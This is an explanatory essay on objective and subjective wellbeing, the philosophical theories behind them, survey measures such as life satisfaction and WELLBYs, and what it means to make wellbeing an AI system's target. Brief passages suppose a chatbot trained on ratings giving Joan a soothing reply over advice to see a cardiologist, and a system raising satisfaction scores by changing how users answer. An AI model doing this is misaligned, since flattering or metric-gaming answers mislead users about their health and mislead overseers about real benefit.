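# Objective and subjective wellbeing as targets for AI systems

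## What is the difference between objective and subjective wellbeing?

Wellbeing is what is ultimately good for a person, meaning how well their life goes for them. It excludes things that are good only as a means to something else. Wealth is the usual example, as in Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). Wellbeing also differs from moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good and may help those who receive it, but leaves open whether giving was good for the donor.

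Subjective wellbeing is how a person feels and how they judge their own life. Objective wellbeing is the degree to which a person has goods such as health, knowledge, security and friendship, regardless of how they feel about their life. The two tend to go together, but a person can be high in one and low in the other. This matters to anyone who builds an AI system for the public, because a product can improve its users' mood without improving their health or friendships, or teach them a great deal while making them miserable.

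In a hypothetical example, Joan is seventy-four and her heart is failing. Her friends have died or moved away, and she has made no new ones. She is still content. She enjoys the radio and the view from her window, and when a survey interviewer asks how satisfied she is with her life, from 0 to 10, she says 9. Peter is forty, healthy and a skilled carpenter, with a husband who loves him and two old friends he can rely on in an emergency. Asked the same question, Peter says 4. He cannot name anything that is missing, but this is not the life he had in mind.

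Joan's subjective wellbeing is high and her objective wellbeing is low. Peter's objective wellbeing is high, but his low score of 4 measures only one part of subjective wellbeing, life satisfaction, which is a person's overall judgement of their life. Affect, meaning pleasant and unpleasant feelings at a given moment or over a short period, is a separate part, and Peter may well laugh through most dinners and still answer 4. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a set of guidelines for national statistics offices, groups both under "good mental states" and adds a third part, eudaimonia, which is a person's sense that what they do is worthwhile and that they are competent and free to run their own life. Eudaimonia is also subjective, because the interviewer records whether Joan feels her days are worthwhile but cannot record whether they are.

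Objective wellbeing has no equally short definition and is defined by lists instead. In the OECD's framework, subjective wellbeing is one component of wellbeing, alongside income, health, knowledge and skills, safety, environmental quality and social connections. A statistician's list like this one can mix things that are good in themselves with things that are useful for getting them, such as income.

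People disagree about which of the two is better off, partly because "subjective" and "objective" each have two meanings. They can describe a theory about why things are good for people, or they can describe where a piece of evidence came from. Someone who holds either kind of theory can use either kind of evidence.

### Why a thing is good for someone

Subjective and objective theories of wellbeing disagree about whether a thing benefits a person because of their attitude to it or regardless of that attitude. Suppose Joan has no friends and wants none. Her lack of friends doesn't make her worse off if things are good for people only because people want them, but it does if friendship is good for people whatever their attitude to it.

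Philosophers mostly sort the answers into three families, following a scheme that Derek Parfit published in 1984, and they dispute all three.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well for the person living it. Pleasure here includes every kind of enjoyment, such as enjoying a hot bath or a mathematical proof. For a hedonist, Joan's failing heart is bad for her only to the extent that it causes her pain or deprives her of enjoyment.

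According to desire theory, a life goes well so far as the person gets what they want, or what they would want if informed. They must actually get it, and feeling that they have is not enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone who longs to write a great novel does not get their wish by hallucinating that they have written one.

According to objective-list theory, certain things are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. The list commonly includes knowledge and friendship, and it can include pleasure. Most objective-list theorists would say that Joan lacks something important and that Peter has much of what is good for a person, though those who count enjoyment would also want to know whether Peter enjoys his evenings.

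Two theorists can agree about which things are good and still disagree about why. For example, a hedonist and a desire theorist may both hold that the radio is good for Joan, the hedonist because listening is pleasant and the desire theorist because she wants to listen. This difference is easy to miss, partly because it has no practical effect in most lives.

The three families also leave out theories based on life satisfaction, which is neither pleasure, nor the fulfilment of desire, nor an item on the usual lists. The philosopher Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, gives the example of a theory on which a person is well off when they are satisfied with their life and the satisfaction does not rest on a fundamental error about it. A woman who is happy because she falsely believes that her husband adores her would not count as well off on this theory. The omission is awkward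 because life satisfaction is what official surveys most often measure.

### Why hedonism is hard to place

Although pleasure is a state of mind, hedonism is an objective theory if the test is whether what is good for a person depends on their attitudes, because it holds that pleasure is good for people whether they want it or not. Van Cleave's *Human well-being* illustrates this with a person who sincerely wants to be unhappy all the time because they think unhappiness is the fitting condition for them. If they get their wish, their life is going well according to desire theory but badly according to hedonism, regardless of their opinion. Van Cleave therefore classes hedonism as objective, but concedes that it is "a very subjective kind of objectivism", since it counts almost any way of living as good if the person enjoys it.

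How much hedonism differs from desire theory depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure itself involves wanting something, the two theories are closer. Heathwood defends a strong version of this view in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, arguing that pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire, and so the most plausible forms of hedonism and desire theory are the same. If he is right, it is hard even to describe a person who feels pleasure without desiring anything.

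Clark advises against classifying theories of wellbeing as "objective" or "subjective" at all. People have used "subjective" to mean that wellbeing is a mental state, that nobody can correct a person's own judgment of it, that it is up to the person to choose, or that others have no business interfering with it. These are different claims. Pain, for example, is a mental state, but hardly anyone chooses it, and the fact that it is mental doesn't imply that a doctor shouldn't treat it.

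This seems right as advice about theories. Social scientists can still keep their terms, because they use them to classify what a person has, without taking a position on why it is good. Joan's enjoyment is part of her subjective wellbeing and her heart condition is part of her objective wellbeing, however we classify hedonism.

### Where the evidence comes from

*Subjective Measures of Well-being* (Veenhoven, 2004) separates the matter being measured from the data used to measure it, which can come from the person's own report or from outside. A tumour exists whether or not the patient knows of it, and a laboratory can detect it without asking them anything. The patient can also report on their own health, and their mood can be either self-reported or estimated by an observer, which gives four combinations of matter and data.

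| What the measure is about | The person's own report | Evidence from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings and judgements | Joan answers 9 when an interviewer asks about life satisfaction | A nurse watches Joan for an afternoon and rates her mood |
| Goods a person has whatever they feel | Joan tells the interviewer how many close friends she has | A cardiologist scans her heart |

Joan's number of friends is objective even though she reports it herself, because she could miscount and a neighbour could correct her. People misclassify this combination more often than any other. OECD guidance treats self-reported income the same way, since the respondent's figure refers to something others could observe. Whether Joan has *enough* friends is subjective, because the answer depends partly on her own standard.

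The opposite case, outside evidence about a feeling, includes more than nurses' assessments. Veenhoven mentions suicide as an outside measure of happiness. Software that guesses a user's mood from their voice or typing also estimates a mental state from the outside, and the user may know better.

In practice, measures are often partly objective and partly subjective. Veenhoven distinguishes nine types of health measure, including a doctor's diagnosis that relies on the patient's complaints and the use of painkillers as a sign of feeling ill.

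None of this settles which theory of wellbeing is correct. A hedonist might use hospital records, because illness tends to hurt, and an objective-list theorist might use a mood survey, because enjoyment is on the list. A desire theorist may need outside evidence more than either of them. Suppose Joan most wants her daughter abroad to be happy, and the daughter is hiding an unhappy marriage. On a desire theory, Joan's wellbeing depends on whether she gets what she wants, but she can't reliably report whether she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that many researchers and respondents in the psychology of happiness assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it. Using or answering a questionnaire does not commit them to that view.

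### What it means for an AI system to have a target

An indicator is a measured quantity that someone takes as evidence of wellbeing, such as Joan's 9 or Peter's blood pressure. A target is what developers build or train a system to increase. In machine learning the target is usually a number, and training raises it by making small adjustments to the system's internal settings over a very large number of examples. Developers often can't compute the thing they want, so they optimise a measurable quantity in its place, called a proxy.

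Take a recommender, the program that decides which posts appear at the top of a social media feed. In a common design, a model estimates how likely the user is to click on each candidate post, to like it, to comment on it and so on. Engineers give each action a weight, and the program ranks the posts by the weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted chance of an action and each w is its weight. The target is engagement: how much people use a product, counted in time, clicks, messages or return visits. Neither kind of wellbeing appears anywhere in the formula. A defender can reply that people click on what they want, and the reply has a pedigree, since economists have long treated choices as revealing the preferences whose satisfaction makes people better off. On that reading engagement is a proxy for getting what one wants, with the evidence coming from behaviour.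 It is a weak one for Peter at one in the morning, still scrolling and wishing that he were asleep.

A chatbot can instead be trained on ratings, where users mark an answer as good or bad, or pick the better of two. Developers typically train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Ratings seem closer to subjective wellbeing than clicks are, because they are the person's own report. But the user is rating one answer, usually moments after reading it, rather than their life as a whole. If Joan asks whether her swollen ankles matter, a soothing reply may please her more than one that sends her to the cardiologist she needs.

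Exam results, the measure for a tutoring program, are external evidence of knowledge, which is an objective good. They are still a proxy, because an exam tests only part of what a student knows on a single day. They also don't measure whether the student has come to love or dread algebra.

People can use exam results to evaluate a tutoring program or to train it. To evaluate it, a school might use the program for a year, compare its pupils' marks with those of a similar class, and decide whether to renew the contract. To train it, the company might feed the marks back into the program so that it gives more of whatever hints and exercises preceded higher marks. Let θ be the program's settings and M(θ) the average mark that pupils get under them. Evaluation measures M(θ) for a fixed θ, while training searches for the θ that makes M(θ) as large as possible. Training will use any method that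 raises M(θ), including drilling pupils in the format of the questions.

The line between evaluation and training is less clear in practice than in the notation. Suppose the company never trains the tutor on exam marks, but tries forty versions each year and ships the one whose pupils score highest. Each trial is an evaluation, but choosing among the forty is a search for a higher M. This search is slower and coarser than training, and becomes more like training with every round. How people use a measure therefore matters as much as which measure they pick. If a company asked a sample of its chatbot's users the 0-to-10 question once a year and published the average, the question would be only an indicator. If the company trained the chatbot to raise the answers, the question would become a proxy, and Peter's 4 could go up because his life had improved or because the chatbot had changed how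 he answers.

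## Which conception of wellbeing has the better arguments?

Suppose that after using a chatbot, Peter sincerely rates his life a 9 instead of a 4. He feels better and thinks better of his life, but his health, work and marriage haven't changed. A hedonist would say that he is now much better off, while an objective-list theorist would say that he has gained some enjoyment and little else. Each can point to cases where the other's theory has implausible implications, and much of the philosophical debate consists of presenting such cases and trying to explain them away.

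### The experience machine

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) imagines a device that gives people any experience they like. A customer floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate their brain, so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. The customer picks two years of experiences from a large library, comes out briefly to choose the next two, and while inside doesn't know that none of it is happening. Anyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

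Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine. He thought people want to do things as well as experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and a body in a tank is not brave, kind or witty. And they want contact with a reality that human beings did not build.

Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, compares the passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it. Lorenzo Buscicchi, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, thinks the most convincing version is an inference to the best explanation:

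1. If only mental states affected how well a person's life went, a life on the machine would be better for them than a real life with less pleasure in it.
2. Most people judge that it would not be better.
3. The best explanation of their judgement is that contact with reality is itself good for a person.
4. So something besides mental states affects how well a life goes.

If the argument works against hedonism, it also works against the view that wellbeing is life satisfaction, since the customer in the tank would rate their life a 10. Desire theorists have to accept that the machine would be good for the minority of people who want to plug in, though they usually think the argument doesn't affect their view, because most people want a real life and the machine wouldn't give them one. In a later version of the argument, from 1989, Nozick wrote that connection to reality is important "whether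 or not we desire it", so his own case did not rest on desire.

The best reply is that people refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's case to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Some cited responsibilities to other people, which are a moral reason for staying but have no bearing on what would be good for the students themselves.

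Status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, could also explain the refusals. Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013) describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10 per cent accepted a free offer to swap. The same bias may well make people reluctant to swap their current life for another.

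Adam Kolber proposed in 1994 to test for this bias by reversing the story, and Felipe De Brigard ran the experiment in 2010. He asked participants to imagine learning that they had been on a machine all along and could now stay or leave. When the real life waiting for them was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay, but this is weak evidence of bias because almost anyone would want to avoid prison. The version in which they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco gives better evidence, since only half chose to leave. However, leaving also meant losing everyone they knew, and Weijers accepts that this may have made the bias look larger than it was. The samples were also small, with 24 people answering the prison version.

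Weijers tried to remove the bias rather than reverse it. He asked participants to advise a stranger who had spent half his life on a machine and half in reality, and whose most enjoyable experiences had nearly all happened on the machine. About 55 per cent said the stranger should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that the fairest version of the thought experiment gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

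In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) pointed out that in an earlier version of the story, Boris would gain a great deal of pleasure by plugging in. Someone could therefore advise him to do so while still thinking that contact with reality was good for him, just less good than that much pleasure. Rowland rewrote the story so that the two lives were equally happy and gave it to 81 people online. Seventy-three chose the real life, and seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine was safer or more pleasant.

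Buscicchi regards this study as badly flawed because participants could not answer "equally good". Even someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters loses nothing by choosing the life that is also real. But Rowland also asked for written explanations. Of the 73 participants who chose reality, only one said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. This is decent evidence that they were not just hedging, although people often invent reasons for gut judgements after the fact.

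In *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions and the bipartite characterization of well-being*, Stevenson (2018) argues that people in these experiments are calculating trade-offs rather than reporting what they think valuable in itself. This would explain why their answers vary so much with the options offered. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasure but leaves the person's view of the world intact, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard again points to status quo bias, adds risk aversion, and cites people who find meaning in the virtual world Second Life.

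The experience machine does not refute mental-state theories of wellbeing, though Weijers counted 28 scholars who had treated it as a refutation. The experiments support the weaker claim that many people place some value on contact with reality and that about half would give it up for enough pleasure.

Nozick's later text has two arguments that don't rely on the experience machine. In one, he asks readers to draw a person's happiness as a curve over time, then compare a rising curve with a falling one that has the same total happiness. Most people prefer the rising life, so simply adding up happy moments leaves something out, even for someone who cares only about happiness. A hedonist can accept this and count the shape of the curve as well.

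The other argument is harder for a hedonist to answer. Few parents would want their child to have a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions the child would never detect, with friends who mocked them in private and a spouse who had secret affairs. Fear of a malfunction or of giving up a familiar life can't explain the parents' reluctance, since the story involves neither. A hedonist can say that we are repelled by how the friends and spouse behave, but most people would also feel sorry for the child.

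### Contentment with too little

The deceived child is wrong about the facts, but other people know their circumstances well enough and are still content with very little. In his Cambridge lectures, *The Standard of Living* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen cannot believe that this man is doing well just because he is happy.

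Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, a book of 1983, named the phenomenon after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. An adaptive preference is a preference or contentment formed by adjusting to poor circumstances. Elster was asking whether a just society should go by what people want, but the same argument applies to what is good for one person:

1. People who cannot have something often stop wanting it, or become content without it.
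2. If wellbeing were satisfaction, or getting what one wants, they would then be as well off as people who want the thing and have it.
3. They are not as well off.
4. So wellbeing is neither satisfaction nor getting what one wants.

Elster also objected on practical grounds that if people's wants adapted without limit, whatever anyone did for them would satisfy them, so the advice to satisfy people's wants would be useless.

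Satisfaction is more exposed to this argument than desire is. As Sen observes, it isn't puzzling that a person can learn to be happy without something they still value. He also shows that enjoyment and preference can move in opposite directions. Suppose a woman prefers a flat to a bedsit throughout, but enjoys everything less in the second year than in the first. The bedsit would give her 5 units of enjoyment in the first year and 2 in the second, while the flat would give her 6 and then 3. (Sen gives only the order, and the numbers are for illustration.) If she moves from the bedsit to the flat between the two years, she goes up in her own ranking while her enjoyment falls from 5 to 3. Adaptation can have the opposite effect, so that a person moves down in their own ranking but enjoys life more. A desire theorist can say that this person is worse off, which is the natural verdict, and has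 difficulty only when the desire itself has faded.

Philosophers disagree about how often the desire for a better life fades. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed in an abusive marriage for years before leaving. A desire theorist can answer that such a woman may never have wanted the abuse, but preferred a marriage with abuse to having no home or income. If so, she was badly off because she could not have the life she wanted. *Adaptive Preferences: An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives* reports a survey in which ordinary people considered a woman who endures domestic violence, and tended to see adaptive attitudes as rational, free and part of who the person is. Their opinion doesn't show that she is well off, but it counts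 against treating adaptation as a defect in her mind.

### How far can an attitude be idealised?

Defenders of satisfaction and desire theories commonly respond to cases in which desire really has faded by limiting whose attitudes count, and when. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), holds that people are well off when they are authentically satisfied with their lives, meaning that their satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Sen's labourer fails this test if propaganda produced his contentment.

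Peter Railton proposed a test for desires in two 1986 papers. On his account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The test is what the informed self would want for the actual self, rather than for himself, because their needs differ. For example, the actual Lonnie needs a doctor's advice that the informed Lonnie would have no use for.

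Lonnie is an easy case because he wants to feel better and is wrong only about how to do it. The method can go much further with Joan, who is content but friendless and has a failing heart. We could imagine that she knows whether her heart is treatable, then add a vivid sense of what it would be like to have close friends again, then take away the years of loss that taught her not to expect any. This imagined woman might want the real Joan to move to another town and join a choir, but it isn't clear why Joan should listen to her.

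Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person who had absorbed all the information about every life open to them might have such a different character that their wishes would carry no authority for the original person. A year earlier, David Sobel had doubted that one mind could hold all this information. Some lives feel as they do partly because the people living them don't know the alternatives, so nobody can experience such a life as those people do while remembering all the others.

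Sumner's version stays closer to the actual person, because he counts information as relevant only if it would change how that person feels about their life. If Joan listened to the cardiologist and felt no different about her life, her contentment would still count. But a thoroughly conditioned labourer might also hear everything and feel no different. To exclude him, Sumner has to require autonomy, so he needs a way to tell indoctrination from upbringing. Since everyone's wants are shaped by something, it is hard to say which influences disqualify a person's contentment without already having a view about which results are bad for them, and such a view looks like an objective theory.

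Elster's chapter suggests a way to draw part of the line without one. It opens with the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if it did not rest on an illusion about the grapes. By this standard, Joan's contentment is suspect if she has persuaded herself that friends are more trouble than they are worth, but sound if she knows what she has lost and enjoys the radio anyway. For both Joan and Lonnie, the easiest corrections to defend are to beliefs the person would want to get right. A theorist who also replaces what the person cares about needs a justification other than that the person wants the change.

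### Objections to lists

Objective-list theorists have no difficulty with the contented labourer, who lacks health, rest and freedom whatever he feels. They have more difficulty with people who have the goods on the list and get nothing from them. In one of the same papers, *Facts and Values*, Railton argued that what is good for someone must be able to engage them, and that any other view of their good would be alienated from them. Philosophers call this the resonance requirement, and it gives an argument against lists:

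1. A thing is good for a person only if they would find it attractive to some degree, at least if they were rational and informed.
2. According to objective-list theorists, things such as friendship and knowledge are good even for people whom they would leave cold under those conditions.
3. So objective-list theory is false.

If a hermit has had good friends, understands what friendship offers and is glad to be rid of it, it is odd to insist that friends would still be good for him. This suggests that a thing must attract a person in order to be good for them. One reply is to reject that requirement. Sen thinks that "I desire x because I value it" makes much better sense than the reverse, and Nozick takes the same view of contact with reality. But even if desire doesn't create value, a thing might still need some response from a person in order to be good for *them*. Severe depression is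 a stronger objection to the requirement, because recovery is good for a severely depressed person even though nothing attracts them. Railton can answer that recovery would attract them if they were rational and informed, but then he has to say how much idealising he will allow.

Guy Fletcher, in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013), accepts the requirement and picks a list that meets it: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Each of these already involves the person's attitudes. Nobody is wholly indifferent to a friend, for example, so any friendship the hermit had would engage him. To meet the requirement, Fletcher leaves out health and knowledge, two of the goods governments most often measure. He can count them only as means to, or parts of, other things.

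Critics also object that a list of unconnected goods doesn't explain what makes things good for people, as a theory of wellbeing should. Fletcher replies that which things are good for people and why they are good are separate questions. A hedonist also has a list, with pleasure as its only item, and when asked why pleasure is good for people can only say that it is. This seems a fair answer, though Fletcher asks us to accept six unexplained goods and the hedonist only one.

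With several goods there is also the problem of comparing them. Sen describes how far one can get without weights. Let gᵢ(x) be the amount of good i in life x. Then life x is better than life y if

gᵢ(x) ≥ gᵢ(y) for every good i, and gᵢ(x) > gᵢ(y) for at least one.

Sen calls this a partial ordering, since it leaves many pairs of lives unranked. Joan and Peter are one such pair, because she has more contentment and he has more health and friendship. Ranking them requires judging how much each good matters.

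List theories are accused of arbitrariness because different authors draw up different lists, and choosing one is arbitrary if no method can settle which is right. List theorists answer that we can compare two lives that differ in only one respect, as Rowland did with reality, and ask which is better for the person. This method is fallible. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the experience machine. But hedonists rely on the same kind of judgements to show that pleasure is good, so the unreliability of these judgements doesn't favour hedonism. It is a reason to distrust long lists and precise weights.

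### Hybrid theories

Hedonists are right that a good life should appeal to the person living it, and list theorists are right that it matters what the person enjoys. Parfit suggested in 1984 that each side might be half right. On a hybrid theory, a life goes well when the person enjoys or endorses things that are worth having. Shelly Kagan has discussed a version called "enjoying the good". Nozick reaches a similar view, suggesting that people want a life to which happiness is a fitting response.

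A simplified formula shows how the parts fit together. For each thing i in a person's life, let eᵢ be how much they enjoy it and gᵢ how worthwhile it is. A hedonist adds up the e's. A hybrid theorist multiplies before adding:

W = e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + eₙgₙ

A product is zero if either factor is zero. The novel "written" in the tank contributes nothing because g is zero, and neither does an opera that bores Peter, because e is zero. The theory therefore meets the resonance requirement, and it gives Sen's labourer a low score because his life contains little worth enjoying.

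The standard objection also comes from the zeros. On this view, a teenager who never thinks about their perfect health gets no direct benefit from it, and someone who spends a pleasant hour popping bubble wrap gets no benefit from the hour. It is hard to believe that a harmless pleasure does nothing for a person. Pain is also an awkward case, because a migraine is bad for a person even if it isn't about anything.

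A hybrid theorist can repair the formula by letting each factor count a little by itself:

W = the sum over all i of (a·eᵢ + b·gᵢ + c·eᵢgᵢ)

Here a, b and c are fixed weights. If b is above zero, the teenager's health counts, but so does the opera that bores Peter, and the theory is an objective list with a bonus for enjoyment. If b is zero and a is above zero, the bubble wrap and the migraine count, worthwhile pleasures count for more, and nothing benefits a person who gets no enjoyment from it. Feldman has described a similar form of hedonism, in which pleasure counts for more when the person is pleased about something true. This second repair keeps most of what made the hybrid attractive. It implies that unnoticed health is good only for what it makes possible, but many people will find that easier to accept than the claim that an hour of harmless fun is worthless.

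### What a powerful helper would do for Joan

Suppose someone benevolent and very powerful wants to do what is best for Joan, leaving aside whether they may do it without her consent. Defenders of different theories of wellbeing would advise them differently.

| Theory | Advice to the helper |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | Treat her heart, since that gives her more years to enjoy, and raise her mood by any safe means, including Nozick's machine |
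| Authentic satisfaction | Make sure she knows the truth about her heart and her life, and if she is still content, treat her contentment as genuine |
| Desire theory | Find out what she wants most, and if it is her daughter's happiness, help the daughter even if Joan never hears of it |
| Informed-desire theory | Work out what Joan would want for herself if she knew what treatment and new company would be like |
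| Objective-list theory | Treat her heart and help her to find friends, even if she feels no lack of them |
| Hybrid theory | Look for people whose company would be worth having and whom she would also enjoy |

They would agree about a lot. Nearly all of them would have the helper relieve Joan's pain and treat her heart, provided the treatment was not too gruelling and she wanted it once she understood it. None of them would ignore her state of mind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, observe that on all the major theories a person's welfare depends partly on their mental life. If Joan liked having visitors, a hedonist and a list theorist would both have the helper arrange visits.

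This agreement covers most of what a nurse or a neighbour does, because nearly everything they can do to make Joan happier also improves her life in other ways. The advice diverges as the helper gains the power to change Joan's feelings, beliefs or desires directly. A hedonist has no objection in principle to giving her a false belief that keeps her permanently cheerful. A desire theorist who counts whatever desires she ends up with has to explain why the helper shouldn't make her want what she already has.

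## How is subjective wellbeing measured, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Every theory in the previous section gives some weight to a person's state of mind, so anyone who wants to help Joan needs to know how she feels and how she thinks her life is going. The usual way to find out is to ask her.

### Questions about life as a whole

Most official surveys rely on a single question. In the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) it reads "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". According to the OECD, close to 90 per cent of its member countries collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys by 2023. The core module has two other questions, on how worthwhile people find the things they do and how much pain they have felt over the past seven days,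 and takes about a minute. The OECD advises statistics offices to publish the average answer together with the share of people who answer 4 or less, which it classes as low life satisfaction.

The polling company Gallup uses the Cantril ladder. People imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and say which step they are on. This is also a judgement of life as a whole, but it encourages people to compare their life with others they could have had. Joan might be very satisfied and still put herself on step 6, because she can easily imagine a life with a healthy heart and her old friends in it.

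The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener developed with colleagues, has five statements instead of one question. People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so the total runs from 5 to 35. *Modeling Bivariate Change in Individual Differences*, a study of personality and life satisfaction, lists all five statements. One is "I am satisfied with my life", another is "the conditions of my life are excellent", and a third is "so far I have gotten the important things I want in life". Joan would agree with the first and might well disagree with the second, so her total could be middling even though she answers 9 to the single question.

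### Questions about feelings

For affect, the OECD recommends asking about yesterday, since none of these questions is meant to record a passing mood. People say how much of the day they felt happy, worried, calm and sad, from 0 for not at all to 10 for all of the time, and a longer version adds five questions. Affect balance is the average of the pleasant answers minus the average of the unpleasant ones. If Joan gives 8 for happy, 9 for calm, 2 for worried and 3 for sad, her affect balance is 8.5 − 2.5 = 6. Yesterday may have been unusual for Joan, but unusual days tend to cancel out in a large sample, so the OECD recommends these questions only for surveys of at least 2,000 people.

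Researchers also use questionnaires that cover longer periods. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule has ten items for positive affect and ten for negative, each rated from 1 to 5. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 has five statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". Each answer scores from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and multiplying the total by 4 gives a score out of 100. The two-week period is meant to capture moods that persist. Researchers also use the WHO-5 to screen for depression.

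People don't remember two weeks of feelings very accurately. Experience sampling avoids this problem by asking them how they feel in the moment. In a 2021 pilot study described by the OECD (2025), Statistics Canada used an app to ask people up to five times a day, for thirty days, how happy, anxious, relaxed and focused they felt. The method is expensive, and tiresome for participants.

The day reconstruction method, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues devised, is a cheaper substitute. People divide the previous day into episodes, note what they were doing and with whom, and rate how they felt in each one. Going through the day episode by episode helps them remember. If episode j lasted hⱼ hours and the person rated it aⱼ, the average for the day is

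A = (h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + … + hₙaₙ) / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

The OECD's version of the diary uses ratings from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). Say Peter records seven hours at his workbench at +1, an hour's commute at −1, a two-hour dinner with his husband at +3 and two hours scrolling in bed at −2. His average is (7 − 1 + 6 − 4) / 12, or about 0.7. His day was mildly pleasant on average, but his life satisfaction is still 4.

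Peter isn't an isolated case. Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, gave several of these instruments to more than 4,000 American adults and examined which answers were correlated. Questions about life as a whole formed one cluster, pleasant feelings formed a second, and unpleasant feelings formed a third. People with higher incomes judged their lives much more favourably, but their feelings had no consistent relation to income. A developer who wants to raise "subjective wellbeing" therefore has to specify which part, because a change that raises one part may have little effect on another.

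### WELLBYs

Governments that want to compare policies need a common unit. A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction on the 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. Suppose a town runs a befriending scheme for 1,000 lonely people, and for two years their life satisfaction is on average 0.3 points higher than it would have been without the scheme. The benefit is

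0.3 × 1,000 × 2 = 600 WELLBYs

Nobody can go up by 0.3 on a scale of whole numbers. The average might mean that 300 people went up by one point and the other 700 stayed where they were. The general formula is

W = the sum over all people i and years t of (S¹ᵢₜ − S⁰ᵢₜ) / (1 + ρ)ᵗ

where S¹ is a person's satisfaction with the scheme, S⁰ is what it would have been without it, and ρ is a rate for discounting later years. Nobody can observe S⁰, so researchers estimate it from a comparison group. Lecture slides from the Department of Psychological and Behavioural Science's *Wellbeing for Policy* (2023) suggest 1.5 per cent for ρ. If the first year counts in full, the second year's 300 WELLBYs shrink to about 296.

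The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY. At that value, the befriending scheme is worth £7.8 million before discounting. Officials set the bottom of the range around the central value to fit the value they already put on a year of life in good health, and based the top on research into what people would pay for more life satisfaction.

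Adding up WELLBYs also requires the moral assumption that every person counts equally and the assumption that every point on the scale has the same value (What Works Wellbeing, 2020). Moving one person from 4 to 5 is then worth as much as moving another from 9 to 10.

WELLBYs measure life satisfaction, so a brief lift in mood does not count towards them. Suppose a chatbot makes people feel 2 points happier for ten minutes in each of a million conversations. If the users would rate their satisfaction with their lives the same as before, the chatbot has produced no WELLBYs. Treating the 2 points of mood as points of life satisfaction would wrongly give 38 WELLBYs, worth nearly half a million pounds (2 points × 10 minutes ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year × 1 million conversations).

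A hedonist can object that ten pleasant minutes have some value, and can total minutes of pleasure separately, but there is no agreed way to convert that total into WELLBYs. Frequent good moods might eventually make people more satisfied with their lives. Testing this requires asking users and a comparison group the life satisfaction question, then asking both groups again months later. Asking only at the end of a cheerful conversation would be misleading, because mood can affect the answer and the effect may be gone by the evening.

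### Do people give the same answer twice?

To test reliability, researchers ask the same people the same question again after a gap too short for most lives to have changed. Suppose each answer is y = s + e, where s is the person's stable level of satisfaction and e is noise, such as the effect of a bad night's sleep. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the correlation between the two rounds of answers is

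r = Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity differs between people. So r is the share of the differences in answers that reflects something stable.

Earlier studies cited by Kapteyn and colleagues found a test-retest correlation of about 0.6 for a single life satisfaction question. The correlation is about 0.8 for the Satisfaction With Life Scale, partly because random errors in its five answers tend to cancel out. *Do Existential Variables Mediate Between Religious-Spiritual Facets of Functionality and Psychological Wellbeing* cites correlations of 0.76 for the Cantril ladder after two months and 0.65 after two years, and between 0.39 and 0.71 for the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule among students. A four-question affect scale in a large German survey had a correlation of 0.54 after four to seven weeks, according to *Regional COVID-19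 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany*. Low correlations are less of a concern for affect, since feelings are expected to change.

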